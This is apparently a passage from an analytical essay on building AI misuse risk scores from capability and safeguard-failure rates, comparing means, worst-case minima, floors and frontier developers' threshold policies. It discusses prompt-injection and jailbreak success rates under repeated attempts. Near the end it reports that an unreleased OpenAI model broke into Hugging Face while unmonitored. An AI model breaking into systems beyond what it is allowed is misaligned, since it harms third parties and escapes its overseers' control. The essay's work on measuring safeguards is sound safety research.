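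INFORM's current formula has two factors for a society's weaknesses and one for the danger, so hazard has an exponent of one third, compared with one half for exposure in the current WorldRiskIndex. Halving the danger therefore lowers an INFORM score by 21% and a WorldRiskIndex score by 29%. Capability could lose weight in an AI score in the same way if the score's makers split safeguards into two overlapping measures and weighted all three inputs equally. With A at (0.90, 0.05) and B at (0.10, 0.90), B's geometric mean is 1.4 times A's. If both safeguard measures equalled f, A would score the cube root of 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.13, and B the cube root of 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.43. B's score would then be 3.3 times A's without any change in either model.

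INFORM also uses a geometric mean in reverse at a lower level, to combine natural hazards with human ones. It reverses the scores so that higher is safer, takes the geometric mean and reverses the result. Marin-Ferrer, Vernaccini and Poljansek (2017) explain in *Index for Risk Management INFORM Concept and Methodology Report* that a high score on one kind of hazard is enough to put a country at high risk. If a country scores 9 for one hazard and 1 for the other, its ordinary mean is 5 and its plain geometric mean is 3, but INFORM's reversed version gives 6.5. Guidance from the Joint Research Centre compares Ethiopia and Nigeria, which have about the same ordinary mean. Nigeria gets a higher score from the reversed version because its two hazard scores are further apart.

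This combination seems like a good model for an AI risk score, which could use the reversed mean across separate dangers, such as biological and cyber risks, and the plain one for capability and safeguard failure within each danger. If someone had estimated the expected harms of the separate dangers in the same unit, adding them would still be better than using the reversed mean.

The people who run these indices sometimes misdescribe the effect of geometric means. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024), in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*, describe the mean across INFORM's three parts as penalising unbalanced countries. But under the published formula, scores of 9, 9 and 1 give a risk of 4.3, compared with 6.3 for the ordinary mean, so imbalance makes a country look safer. The WorldRiskReport says that switching to geometric means in 2022 reduced distortion from extreme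 values and highlighted balanced progress. The first claim is true of very high values but not of very low ones. The second is wrong for the same reason as the audit's description. If a country scored 90, 10 and 10 on three kinds of vulnerability, its geometric mean would be 21, compared with an ordinary mean of 37, so one severe weakness would count for less.

A geometric mean can also produce scores that look low. The highest score on the WorldRiskIndex is about 46 out of 100, and the WorldRiskReport explains that this is not a percentage chance of disaster. Similarly, A's score of 0.212 does not mean a 21% chance of harm.

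### Subtracting a penalty for imbalance

Another way to limit compensation is to keep the ordinary mean and adjust it for imbalance. The Mazziotta–Pareto index, named after two statisticians at Italy's national statistics institute, does this with

Score = M ± S² / M

where M is the mean of the inputs and S is their standard deviation. The minus sign is for indices on which higher is better, and the plus sign is for those on which higher is worse. The next table applies both to the four models.

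| Model | Mean (M) | Deviation (S) | Downward penalty | Upward penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.475 | 0.425 | 0.095 | 0.855 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.180 | 0.820 |
| C | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.474 | 0.476 |
| D | 0.750 | 0.150 | 0.720 | 0.780 |

For two equally weighted inputs, the downward version always equals the harmonic mean, because M² − S² equals c × f. The penalty therefore adds nothing new to a score with only c and f.

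The upward version has a serious fault on this scale because better safeguards can make the risk score worse. A scores worse than D, although the two are equally capable and A's safeguards are far better. If D's developer improved its safeguards, the score would fall at first, but once the failure rate dropped below about 0.37, every further improvement would raise it.

Mazziotta and Pareto avoid this problem by first rescaling each measurement to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. In their data on 20 Italian regions, the rescaled values run from about 76 to 118, far too narrow a range for the reversal to occur with two inputs. But the rescaling also makes the choice of average almost irrelevant. Because all the values are far from zero, the geometric mean is never more than 0.3 points below the ordinary mean for any region. A geometric mean therefore limits compensation strongly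 only on a scale where some values are close to zero.

Mazziotta and Pareto also suggest reporting an interval instead of one number. For a risk score, it would run from the mean to the maximum, so A would get 0.475 to 0.90 and C would get 0.475 to 0.50. D's interval starts at 0.75, above the end of C's, so D is riskier than C on any average between the mean and the maximum. A's interval overlaps with all the others, which correctly shows that its rank depends on the form used.

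### Averaging over the whole family

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing a single p by averaging the scores over all values from −1 to 1. Hendrycks and colleagues had scored GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, in ten areas of human cognition and taken the ordinary mean. Fourati objects that a system with no long-term memory shouldn't count as generally intelligent, however good it is at mathematics. He applied the power mean to the same scores:

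| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5 scored 58% on the ordinary mean but 24% on the average over p. It scored zero in its weakest area, storing long-term memories. Fourati supports the new measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable.

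Averaging over p is a sensible way to show how much a score depends on compensation, but someone still has to choose the range. For the invented models, averaging from −1 to 1 gives 0.24 for A, 0.32 for B, 0.47 for C and about 0.74 for D. These scores are within about 0.03 of the geometric means and put the models in the same order. Averaging from 1 to 3 would instead give A a higher risk score than C.

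### Zeros and floors

When p is zero or below, a single zero makes the whole score zero. To prevent this, index makers often replace zeros with a small positive number, called a floor. Fourati uses one millionth. The choice of floor can affect the result more than the data do.

GPT-4 had perfect scores in four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary mean was 80, and its geometric mean with Fourati's floor was 6.3. With a floor of one hundredth of a perfect score, the geometric mean would have been 40. Across all ten areas, the higher floor would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16 to about 39 and GPT-4's from about 0.2 to 9, shrinking GPT-5's lead from nearly 70-fold to about fourfold.

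A floor also makes the geometric mean depend on how much weight a zero has. For GPT-5's five reasoning results, which include one zero, Fourati gives a geometric mean of 19 when the zero has a weight of 10% and 5.5 when all five results count equally. The weighted arithmetic mean is 70.

INFORM uses a much higher floor. It rescales the scores from 0–10 to 1–10 before taking the reversed mean, which brings the result closer to the ordinary mean. The country with hazards of 9 and 1 would score 7.0 with no floor, 6.9 with a floor of 0.1 and 6.5 with INFORM's floor of 1. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek recommend 0.1. They recalculated the index 5,000 times with different floors, weights and ways of filling in missing data, and the usual risk class changed for only 17 of 191 countries. That is reassuring about the floor but less so about the form, because every version they tested used a geometric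 mean across the three parts.

Floors are likely to matter more for AI models, because good safeguards may stop every attempt in a test. Suppose testers find no successful attacks on a model with a capability of 0.90. Its geometric mean is 0.03 with a floor of 0.001 for f, and 0.095 with a floor of 0.01. A weaker model with a capability of 0.10 and an f of 0.05 scores 0.071, so the choice of floor determines which model gets the higher risk score.

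Small nonzero values cause a milder version of the same problem. Reducing f from 0.002 to 0.001 lowers the geometric mean by 29%, as much as reducing it from 0.80 to 0.40. This is correct if the rates are accurate, since each change halves the number of successful attacks. But testers would need thousands of attempts to tell 0.002 from 0.001, and the two measured rates might differ only by chance.

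It seems better to base the floor on the amount of testing. Using the upper 95% limit on the failure rate gives the capable model a geometric mean of 0.16 after 100 attempts without a failure and 0.05 after 1,000, so developers have a reason to test more. Testers would have to use the upper limit for every model, not only those with no failures. Otherwise, a model that failed once in 100 attempts would enter the formula at 0.01 and look safer than one that never failed.

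## Scoring by the worst case: minimum and maximum

People who want a cautious score often use the minimum or maximum to capture the "worst case". The worst case can mean the attack that works best against a model's safeguards, the risk domain in which the model does worst, or the worse of its capability and safeguard scores. Scoring by the worst case makes good sense for attacks and some sense for domains, but usually little sense for combining capability and safeguard scores.

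### The easiest way past the safeguards

Attackers can choose their technique. If one technique gets past a model's safeguards far more often than the others, attackers who know this will use it, and it hardly matters to them how well the safeguards resist the rest.

Suppose testers try five techniques on A and find failure rates of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20. The average is A's usual 0.05, but an informed attacker faces a failure rate of 0.20, which raises A's product from 0.045 to 0.18. Even the maximum is too low for someone who tries each technique once. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one works is

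1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.80) = 0.24

The average is correct only for someone who picks a technique at random and tries it once.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how large the gap can be in practice. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Attackers given 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time overall, but 4.1% when the agent was operating a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it was writing code and 0.0% when it was using other tools. Which figure matters depends on whether attackers can choose their victims. A thief who will rob anyone can look for people whose agents operate computers through the screen, so the relevant rate is 4.1%. For someone attacking a particular company whose agents only write code, it is 0.3%.

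This argument applies to alternative routes, not to layers an attacker must get through one after another. If a model complies with 10% of harmful requests and a separate monitor misses 2% of them, the two together let through at most 2%. Scoring the pair by its worse layer would give 10%, and the developer would get no credit for the monitor.

FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit, rates safeguards by how much an attacker must spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports costs from $58 to more than $14,000 for four leading models. For the model that was cheapest to jailbreak, the cost in its weakest domain was $24.

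### Attackers who keep trying

A failure rate per attempt also understates the risk from a persistent attacker. If each try succeeds with probability f and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of getting past it at least once. The attacker needs only 69 tries for an even chance.

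The next table applies this to the four invented models, assuming that one success is enough to get a model's help with one attack, which then works with probability c.

| Tries | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

As attackers make more tries, every model's failure rate approaches 1 and its risk score approaches its capability score. A becomes riskier than C at the 16th try, and after 100 tries A's excellent safeguards barely lower its score. If real attackers could retry freely, it would be reasonable to score models by capability alone.

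In practice, tries have a cost. Suppose a developer detects a share d of failed tries and bans the account each time. The chance that an attacker gets through before being banned is then

f / (f + (1 − f) × d)

With f at 0.01 and d at 0.20, this is 4.8%. Without bans, the attacker would be certain to succeed eventually. But someone who can open 20 accounts is back to 63%, so how hard it is to get a new account matters about as much as how good the monitoring is. Monitoring can also reveal which jailbreaks work, so the developer can block them.

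Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Bans do less against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account with the developer. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and gets another try with every agent that reads it.

Tries are also correlated, and several published results can be compared with the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Claude Opus 4.5's failure rates after 1, 10 and 100 tries. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rates after 1 and 15 tries. The last two rows of the table come from Anthropic's system card.

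| Model | Success per try | Tries | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% |

Fable 5.1's rate per try is higher than Fable 5's only because its row comes from a harder test. An automated attacker, trained on the same 40 coding scenarios, got 200 tries at each. It succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios, even though detectors for injected instructions were on. If the tries had been independent, it would have succeeded at least once in about 39.

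The measured rates are lower because some situations are much harder to attack than others. A failure rate of 0.05 could mean that every try has a 5% chance, or that 5% of attacks always work and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating an attack a hundred times doesn't help. Any mixture of easy and hard cases gives a lower figure than the formula gives for the average rate. But the formula still isn't a safe upper limit, because an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than independent tries.

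It therefore seems best to measure the failure rate after many tries directly and to state the number of tries with the score. When testers can't run enough tries, they can extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, and uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk from many more queries. The method assumes that later queries will be of the same kind as the tested ones. That is more plausible for ordinary users than for attackers, who deliberately look for unusual queries.

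### The worst risk domain

The argument about choosing a route is weaker for risk domains. A criminal who wants ransom money is unlikely to switch to biological weapons just because a model has weaker safeguards there. Harms in different domains mostly add up. Suppose one model's expected harms in three domains are 50, 50 and 50, and another's are 60, 5 and 5. Scoring by the maximum ranks the second model as riskier, although its total is 70 and the first model's is 150. The maximum is a fair substitute for the total only when one domain accounts for most of the harm.

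A better reason to score by the worst domain is that some failures may be unacceptable however well the model does elsewhere. The European Union's main water law works this way, as Doorn, Edvardsson Björnberg and Hansson (2026) explain in *Rationality Criteria for Complex Goal Systems*. The law puts each body of surface water in one of five classes, from bad to high. The overall class is the lower of its ecological and chemical classes, and a single failing element can pull down the result. This rule, known as "one-out, all-out", prevents partial improvements from masking a critical problem. It also suits classes that have only an order, because averaging them isn't meaningful.

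Scoring by the worst case hides most progress. According to the European Environment Agency, 29% of Europe's surface waters have good chemical status, but 80% would have it without long-lived pollutants such as mercury. Some aquatic plants are doing better, but this rarely raises the overall ecological status to good. Doorn and colleagues cite a criticism by Hering and others that the rule is more likely to fail water that is actually in good condition, which can lead authorities to spend money on unnecessary measures.

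Doorn and colleagues conclude that the rule should be dropped because water far from the goal can get the same result as water close to it. This is a convincing objection to using the rule to track progress, but a less convincing one to using it to decide whether water is good enough, since mercury does not become less harmful when everything else improves.

The same distinction applies to AI models. If a model's safety scores are 40 for cyberattacks and 70 in three other domains, its developer could raise the three to 95 and the minimum would still be 40. This may be a useful incentive if cyberattacks are where the model could do the most harm, but it directs effort to the wrong place if they are where it could do the least. It seems reasonable to let the worst domain block a release, but anyone who wants to know whether a model is getting safer needs all four scores.

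### The worse of capability and safeguards

Capability and safeguard failure are not alternative routes. Misuse requires both, so an attacker can't pick whichever of the two is more favourable.

The next table shows how the scores of the four invented models respond to one change in each.

| Change | min(c, f) | Product | max(c, f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's failure rate falls from 0.05 to 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.01 | 0.045 → 0.009 | 0.90 → 0.90 |
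| B's failure rate falls from 0.90 to 0.50 | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 0.90 → 0.50 |
| C's capability rises from 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.225 → 0.405 | 0.50 → 0.90 |
| D's failure rate falls from 0.60 to 0.05 | 0.60 → 0.05 | 0.54 → 0.045 | 0.90 → 0.90 |

With the maximum, D's developer gets no credit for preventing 92% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, while B's developer gets a lot of credit for protecting a model that can do hardly any harm. With the minimum, D's developer does get credit, but the score doesn't change when C becomes nearly twice as dangerous. If a model's failure rate is 0.05, its capability could rise from 0.05 to 1 without changing the minimum, although the product would rise twentyfold.

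The minimum has one use, as an upper limit on the risk per attempt. If testers measured c across all attackers, not only among those who get past the safeguards, the chance that the safeguards fail and the attack succeeds can be higher than c × f, but not higher than the smaller of c and f. If the attackers who get past C's safeguards are mostly those skilled enough to use its help, up to 45 attempts in 100 could do harm, twice the rate given by c × f. For A, the limit is 0.05 and the product is 0.045, so this uncertainty hardly matters.

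The maximum is a lower limit on the chance that at least one of the two things happens. That chance is relevant only when either one can do harm by itself, as with the theft of a capable model.

### How noise lowers a minimum

Every test result contains some error, and a minimum tends to pick out the result with the most unlucky error. Suppose a model's true safety score is 80 in every domain, with higher meaning safer, and each measurement has a standard error of 3, which is the typical size of its error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected minimum depends on how many domains the testers cover:

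| Domains tested | Expected minimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 77.5 |
| 5 | 76.5 |
| 10 | 75.4 |
| 20 | 74.4 |

With ten domains, the model appears to be almost five points less safe than it is, although the expected average of the ten results is still 80. More testing within each domain reduces the bias. If testers make four times as many attempts, the standard error halves to 1.5 and the expected minimum rises to 77.7.

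A developer can also raise the score by testing fewer domains. Covering three instead of ten raises the same model's score by about two points on average. Even without noise, leaving out a domain can never lower the minimum, and leaving out the worst one will usually raise it. Retesting only the worst domain and replacing its result also raises the expected minimum, from 75.4 to 76.7. To prevent this, whoever runs the index should fix the list of domains in advance, give no overall score to a model with missing results, and retest either every domain or none.

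The worst case across attacks has the same problem in reverse, because adding an attack can raise the highest failure rate that testers find but never lower it. Emmerson and colleagues found a drop of 14 to 37 points when they counted only each model's worst responses, and part of that drop may come from chance variation between responses.

Test content affects even scores that are not strictly a worst case. In July 2026, Schneier on Security reported a 2.0% failure rate for Claude Opus 5 after 15 tries. By September the rate was 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark. The protections switched on during testing had also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase. Either way, comparing one model's September figure with another's July figure would be a mistake.

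### Error margins near a tie

A score with a passing mark needs a margin of error. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, calculate this margin for a score that combines an AI system's accuracy, explainability and robustness. Testers measure all three on the same sample, so the errors in the measurements are related. The researchers therefore use a paired bootstrap, which draws 2,000 new samples from the test cases, with repeats allowed, and recalculates all the measurements on each one.

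A system passes if its whole 95% interval is above the limit, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise undecided. In one example, the researchers multiply the scores for two checks on a simulated AI agent, one before it acts and one after. The product is 0.808, with an interval from 0.768 to 0.847, so the system passes at a limit of 0.75 but is undecided at 0.80. Treating the two checks' errors as independent narrows the interval to between 0.773 and 0.843, and the system would then pass at a limit of 0.77 when it should be undecided.

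The difference is small here, but assuming independence can make the intervals much less reliable. In simulations where Sokolov and colleagues knew the true score, their paired intervals contained it 94% to 97% of the time. Intervals that assumed independence contained it from 80% to almost 100% of the time.

The usual formula for a score's margin of error doesn't work for a minimum when components tie for lowest. The formula uses how much the score changes when each component changes slightly. If one component is clearly the lowest, the score changes by the same amount as that component and doesn't respond to the others, so the score's margin of error is the same as that component's. But if two components tie at 0.70, lowering either one lowers the minimum, while raising either one alone leaves it at 0.70, so there is no single rate of change to put into the formula. The bootstrap is also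 unreliable at a tie.

Sokolov and colleagues tested this on models that predict whether borrowers will repay. They disturbed the input data more and more until the robustness score crossed the accuracy score. At that point, the bootstrap interval for the minimum was narrower than the formula's by 27% for one model and 23% for another. Neither method is guaranteed to be right there, so the disagreement shows only that users shouldn't trust either. The researchers recommend looking at the interval for each component or using a method designed for such cases.

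The same mathematical problem arises with any minimum, although a frontier AI system is very different from two small models of credit risk. Ties cause the problem, and they may become common because developers who want to raise a minimum will improve the weakest domain until it matches the next weakest.

### Less fragile versions

One alternative is to average the few worst results. For ten domains, each with a true score of 80 and a standard error of 3, the mean of the lowest three is 76.8 on average, compared with 75.4 for the minimum. Progress in any of the three raises the score. But higher scores can again partly compensate for lower ones. A model with 20 in its worst domain and 80 in the next two would score 60, which hides a serious failure.

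Another option is to use a low percentile, such as the score that 10% of the results fall below. This works best with many results. With 1,000 equally good components and the same standard error, the expected minimum would be about 70, while the 10th percentile would be about 76 and would stay there if testers added more components. With only ten domains, the 10th percentile barely differs from the minimum. A low percentile is also a poor choice for attack techniques, because it leaves out the results an attacker would look for.

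Lower confidence bounds seem the most suitable for deciding whether a model is safe enough. For each domain, testers calculate a value that the true score has at most a 5% chance of falling below, and they report the lowest of these values. With a standard error of 3, each bound is 4.9 points below the measured score. The reported value is a valid 95% lower bound for the true minimum, even if domains tie for the lowest true score or the errors are correlated. This is because the bound for the truly worst domain is too high at most 5% of the time, and the reported value can't be higher than that bound.

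The method is cautious. For the model whose true score is 80 in all ten domains, the reported bound would be about 70 on average. With four times as many attempts, the bound would be about 75, so a developer could honestly improve the score by paying for more tests. If higher scores meant more risk, testers would report the highest upper bound instead. A developer could still gain by leaving out a domain, so this method also needs a fixed list of domains.

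## Thresholds: requiring stronger safeguards above a set capability

A threshold rule requires a model's safeguards to meet a set standard only once its capability reaches a set level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research nonprofit METR, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve companies' policies on severe AI risks.

### What the developers require

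The clearest example of this rule is the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used in 2025. Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the existing thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the company had put the required safeguards in place, then tested the model again to confirm that it needed nothing stronger.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect in July. The thresholds remain, but most no longer come with a fixed list of safeguards. One of the four thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such a model, a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely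 to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the product or by stealing the model. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but presents it as a recommendation to the whole industry, which it cannot promise to follow alone. It plans to keep its own protections at least as strong as those it already uses.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risk that remains after safeguards. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and an independent trust must also approve. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if a report is heavily redacted and covers models that can automate AI research.

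OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, for example by giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It reaches Critical if it introduces a new kind of threat. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and it applies the same standard to a Critical model during development. The framework gives no figure for "sufficiently". A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, and the company's leadership decides. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, most of which dates from December 2023.

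OpenAI also has a separate framework for complying with EU law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its coverage depends on legal thresholds for the computing power used in training, so a model could be covered by one of the company's two frameworks and not the other.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets out the steps most explicitly. Google first assesses what a model could do "absent mitigation measures". If the model reaches none of the listed levels, Google deems its risk acceptable without looking at its safeguards. If the model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google can release it only after an internal governance body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. For this, the developers must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough. They must also protect the model against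 theft, or show that their existing security is adequate.

The governance body can consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, how often people have misused similar models, and what other public models can do. If a rival's equally capable model has few protections, Google considers the added risk of its own release low. This may be a correct estimate of added harm, but a model could fail one month and pass the next because another company had released a less protected one. Anthropic instead allows benefits to offset risks, and its reports explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

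Google and OpenAI define their levels by what a model can do and credit safeguards afterwards, which avoids counting the same protection twice. Microsoft's policy, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also quotes, separates the two less clearly. Its lowest level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons includes any model that "does not respond" to questions about such attacks. A knowledgeable model that refused every question could apparently get the lowest capability rating, and a jailbreak could then reveal abilities that the company had not been required to guard.

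### The EU's code and the Chinese zones

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets rules for such policies but lets companies set the thresholds. For each systemic risk, signatories normally define measurable tiers based on capability, and they can also include a model's tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Anthropic made a similar promise, to define the tests for the next safety level before it built models at the current one, but dropped it in March 2025 as unnecessarily complex.

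Under the Code, a company can proceed only if it determines that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It applies its own criteria, which it must justify to the EU's AI Office. It must also leave a safety margin for later gains in capability, tests that don't bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that attackers get around. The Code doesn't define "acceptable", so two signatories could reach different verdicts on the same model while both complying with the Code.

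Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework in 2025 that uses two lines to separate three zones of risk. In the green zone, below the yellow line, a developer can deploy a model with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, the model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Beyond the red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both. The lines reflect what the model can do, where people will use it and who might attack with it. A model's zone therefore depends on its setting, which the developer has to judge along with the test results.

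Most of these rules allow a developer to release a more capable model if its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If such a limit were absolute, a model above it would fail even with f = 0.

### The cliff at the line

The rule for the four invented models fails any model with c of at least 0.70 and f above 0.10. A model with c = 0.69 and no safeguards passes, even though its product is 0.69 and it would give about 69 dangerous answers in a hundred attempts. A model with c = 0.70 and f = 0.11 fails, even though its product is 0.077 and it would give about 8.

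Above the capability threshold, lower capability can't compensate for a failure rate that is slightly too high. A model with c = 1.00 and f = 0.10 passes, although its product of 0.10 is higher than 0.077. The result also stays the same after any change that leaves a model on the same side of both limits. Model C, at (0.50, 0.45), would still pass if its developer switched off every safeguard, and model A would get the same result if its failure rate fell from 0.05 to 0.005.

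A smooth rule would tighten the safeguard requirement as capability rises:

Pass if f ≤ r / c

Here r is the highest product that the rule's makers will accept, and they could base it on expected harm. With r = 0.05, the failure rate can be at most 0.10 when c is 0.50, and at most 0.056 when c is 0.90. If c is 0.05 or less, the model needs no safeguards. The next table compares the two rules.

| Model | c | f | Product | Threshold rule | Highest f under the smooth rule | Smooth rule |
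|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | Pass | 0.056 | Pass |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | Pass | 0.50 | Fail |
| C | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.225 | Pass | 0.10 | Fail |
| D | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.540 | Fail | 0.056 | Fail |
| Just below the line | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.690 | Pass | 0.072 | Fail |
| Just above the line | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.077 | Fail | 0.071 | Fail |

The smooth rule passes only A. With r = 0.10 it would also pass B and the model just above the line, but C and the unguarded model just below the line would still fail.

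Danger rises steeply with capability, which makes a sharp threshold somewhat easier to defend but doesn't justify requiring strong safeguards at a capability of 0.70 and none at 0.69. The rise is steep because a long attack fails if any one step fails. If an attack has 20 steps and a model completes each with probability c, the whole attack succeeds about 12% of the time when c is 0.90 and about once in a million times when c is 0.50. Requiring no safeguards of C would then be quite reasonable. But the chance of success is only a third higher when c is 0.70 than when it is 0.69.

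Developers have good reason not to use the smooth rule, because they can't yet calculate it. Dividing r by c requires a capability score with a true zero, but developers describe their capability levels in words. A threshold only requires the levels to be ranked. With a threshold, engineers also know well in advance what they have to build.

### Tightening within a tier

A developer can get much of the benefit of the smooth rule by using more tiers. Suppose a tier covers capabilities from a to b, and the rule requires f ≤ r/b throughout. Then no model that passes can have a product above r. However, a model at the bottom of the tier needs safeguards b/a times stricter than the smooth rule would require.

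With r = 0.05, the tiers have to cover capabilities from 0.05 to 1, a twentyfold range. If there are n tiers and b/a is the same for each, then

b/a = 20^(1/n)

A single tier can be 20 times too strict, compared with 2.7 times for three tiers and 1.8 times for five. The three tiers would begin at capabilities of 0.05, 0.14 and 0.37, and would allow failure rates of up to 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05 respectively. Five written descriptions are not much harder to produce than two. Most of the sudden jump in required safeguards therefore seems avoidable without better measurements, as long as experts can place the descriptions in the right order and roughly the right distance apart.

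Google took a small step in this direction in April 2026 by adding "tracked" levels below some of its critical levels. A model that reaches a tracked level gets an assessment of its remaining risk but doesn't need a full safety case.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers specify how their safeguard requirements strengthen, even within a single tier, as a model gives more help with biological weapons. It also recommends a separate verdict for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have different safeguards for the public, business customers and vetted scientists. In the notation used here, a model has one value of c but several values of f.

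The GovAI report also sketches how results for different kinds of safeguards could combine into "safeguard levels". Evaluators would assess the model's refusals, access controls and monitoring after release, then judge whether together they were adequate against a given type of attacker. Tying the level to a type of attacker is useful in cases like the earlier example, where all five successful attacks on A came from experts. A could get a high level against novices and a low one against experts.

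A safeguard level also combines several results, so whoever defines it must choose how to combine them. If evaluators average the results, a high score for monitoring can offset a low score for jailbreak resistance, even where the monitoring is too slow to stop a single damaging answer. It would be better to attack the complete set of safeguards and base the level on how often, or how quickly, each type of attacker gets through. Access controls are harder to test this way, so evaluators may have to rely on judgement for them. GovAI describes the scheme as preliminary and leaves most of these choices open.

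### Errors near the line

A small measurement error can reverse the result if a model is close to a threshold. Suppose a model's true capability is 0.72 and testers give it 100 independent tasks. It will score below the 0.70 threshold in more than a quarter of such tests, and the rule will then require no safeguards. With 400 tasks, the chance is still about 17%.

A safety margin reduces this risk. If testers treat any score of 0.62 or above as crossing the line, they will miss a model with a true capability of 0.70 in only about 3% of tests. They will also get more false alarms, because a model with a true capability of 0.60 will score at least 0.62 in about 38% of tests. A margin seems worthwhile when a missed model would do much more harm than unnecessary safeguards would, which is presumably true of biological weapons.

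Google's margins also cover the time between assessments. It sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If experts conclude that a model is still far from that level, Google may move the alert threshold. This is sensible when a poor test triggered the first alert, but a company that moved the threshold after every alert would have no margin left. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer, which the company replaced in October 2024 with informal estimates of how much models might improve. It argued that the science of evaluation was too immature to support an exact figure. That is fair, but outsiders could still have checked an inexact buffer more easily than an informal estimate.

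More tasks and wider margins don't help much if testers misjudge what a model can do. During testing in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin reports, from the account of OpenAI's chief scientist, that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Some of the safeguards existed, but OpenAI had reserved them for the work it considered riskiest and had wrongly excluded this model.

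OpenAI handled its next uncertain case more cautiously. On 7 August it concluded that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then applied its strictest security requirements to all work on Astra and paused the work that did not yet meet them. It did not confirm that Astra had reached the level until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Reaching that level means that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Treating a model that may have crossed a threshold as if it had is also a way to add a safety margin, and it doesn't require choosing a number.

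OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and many research projects had to stop while engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI also set a lower threshold, which requires the monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with tools and the model is at least as capable as its Sol models.

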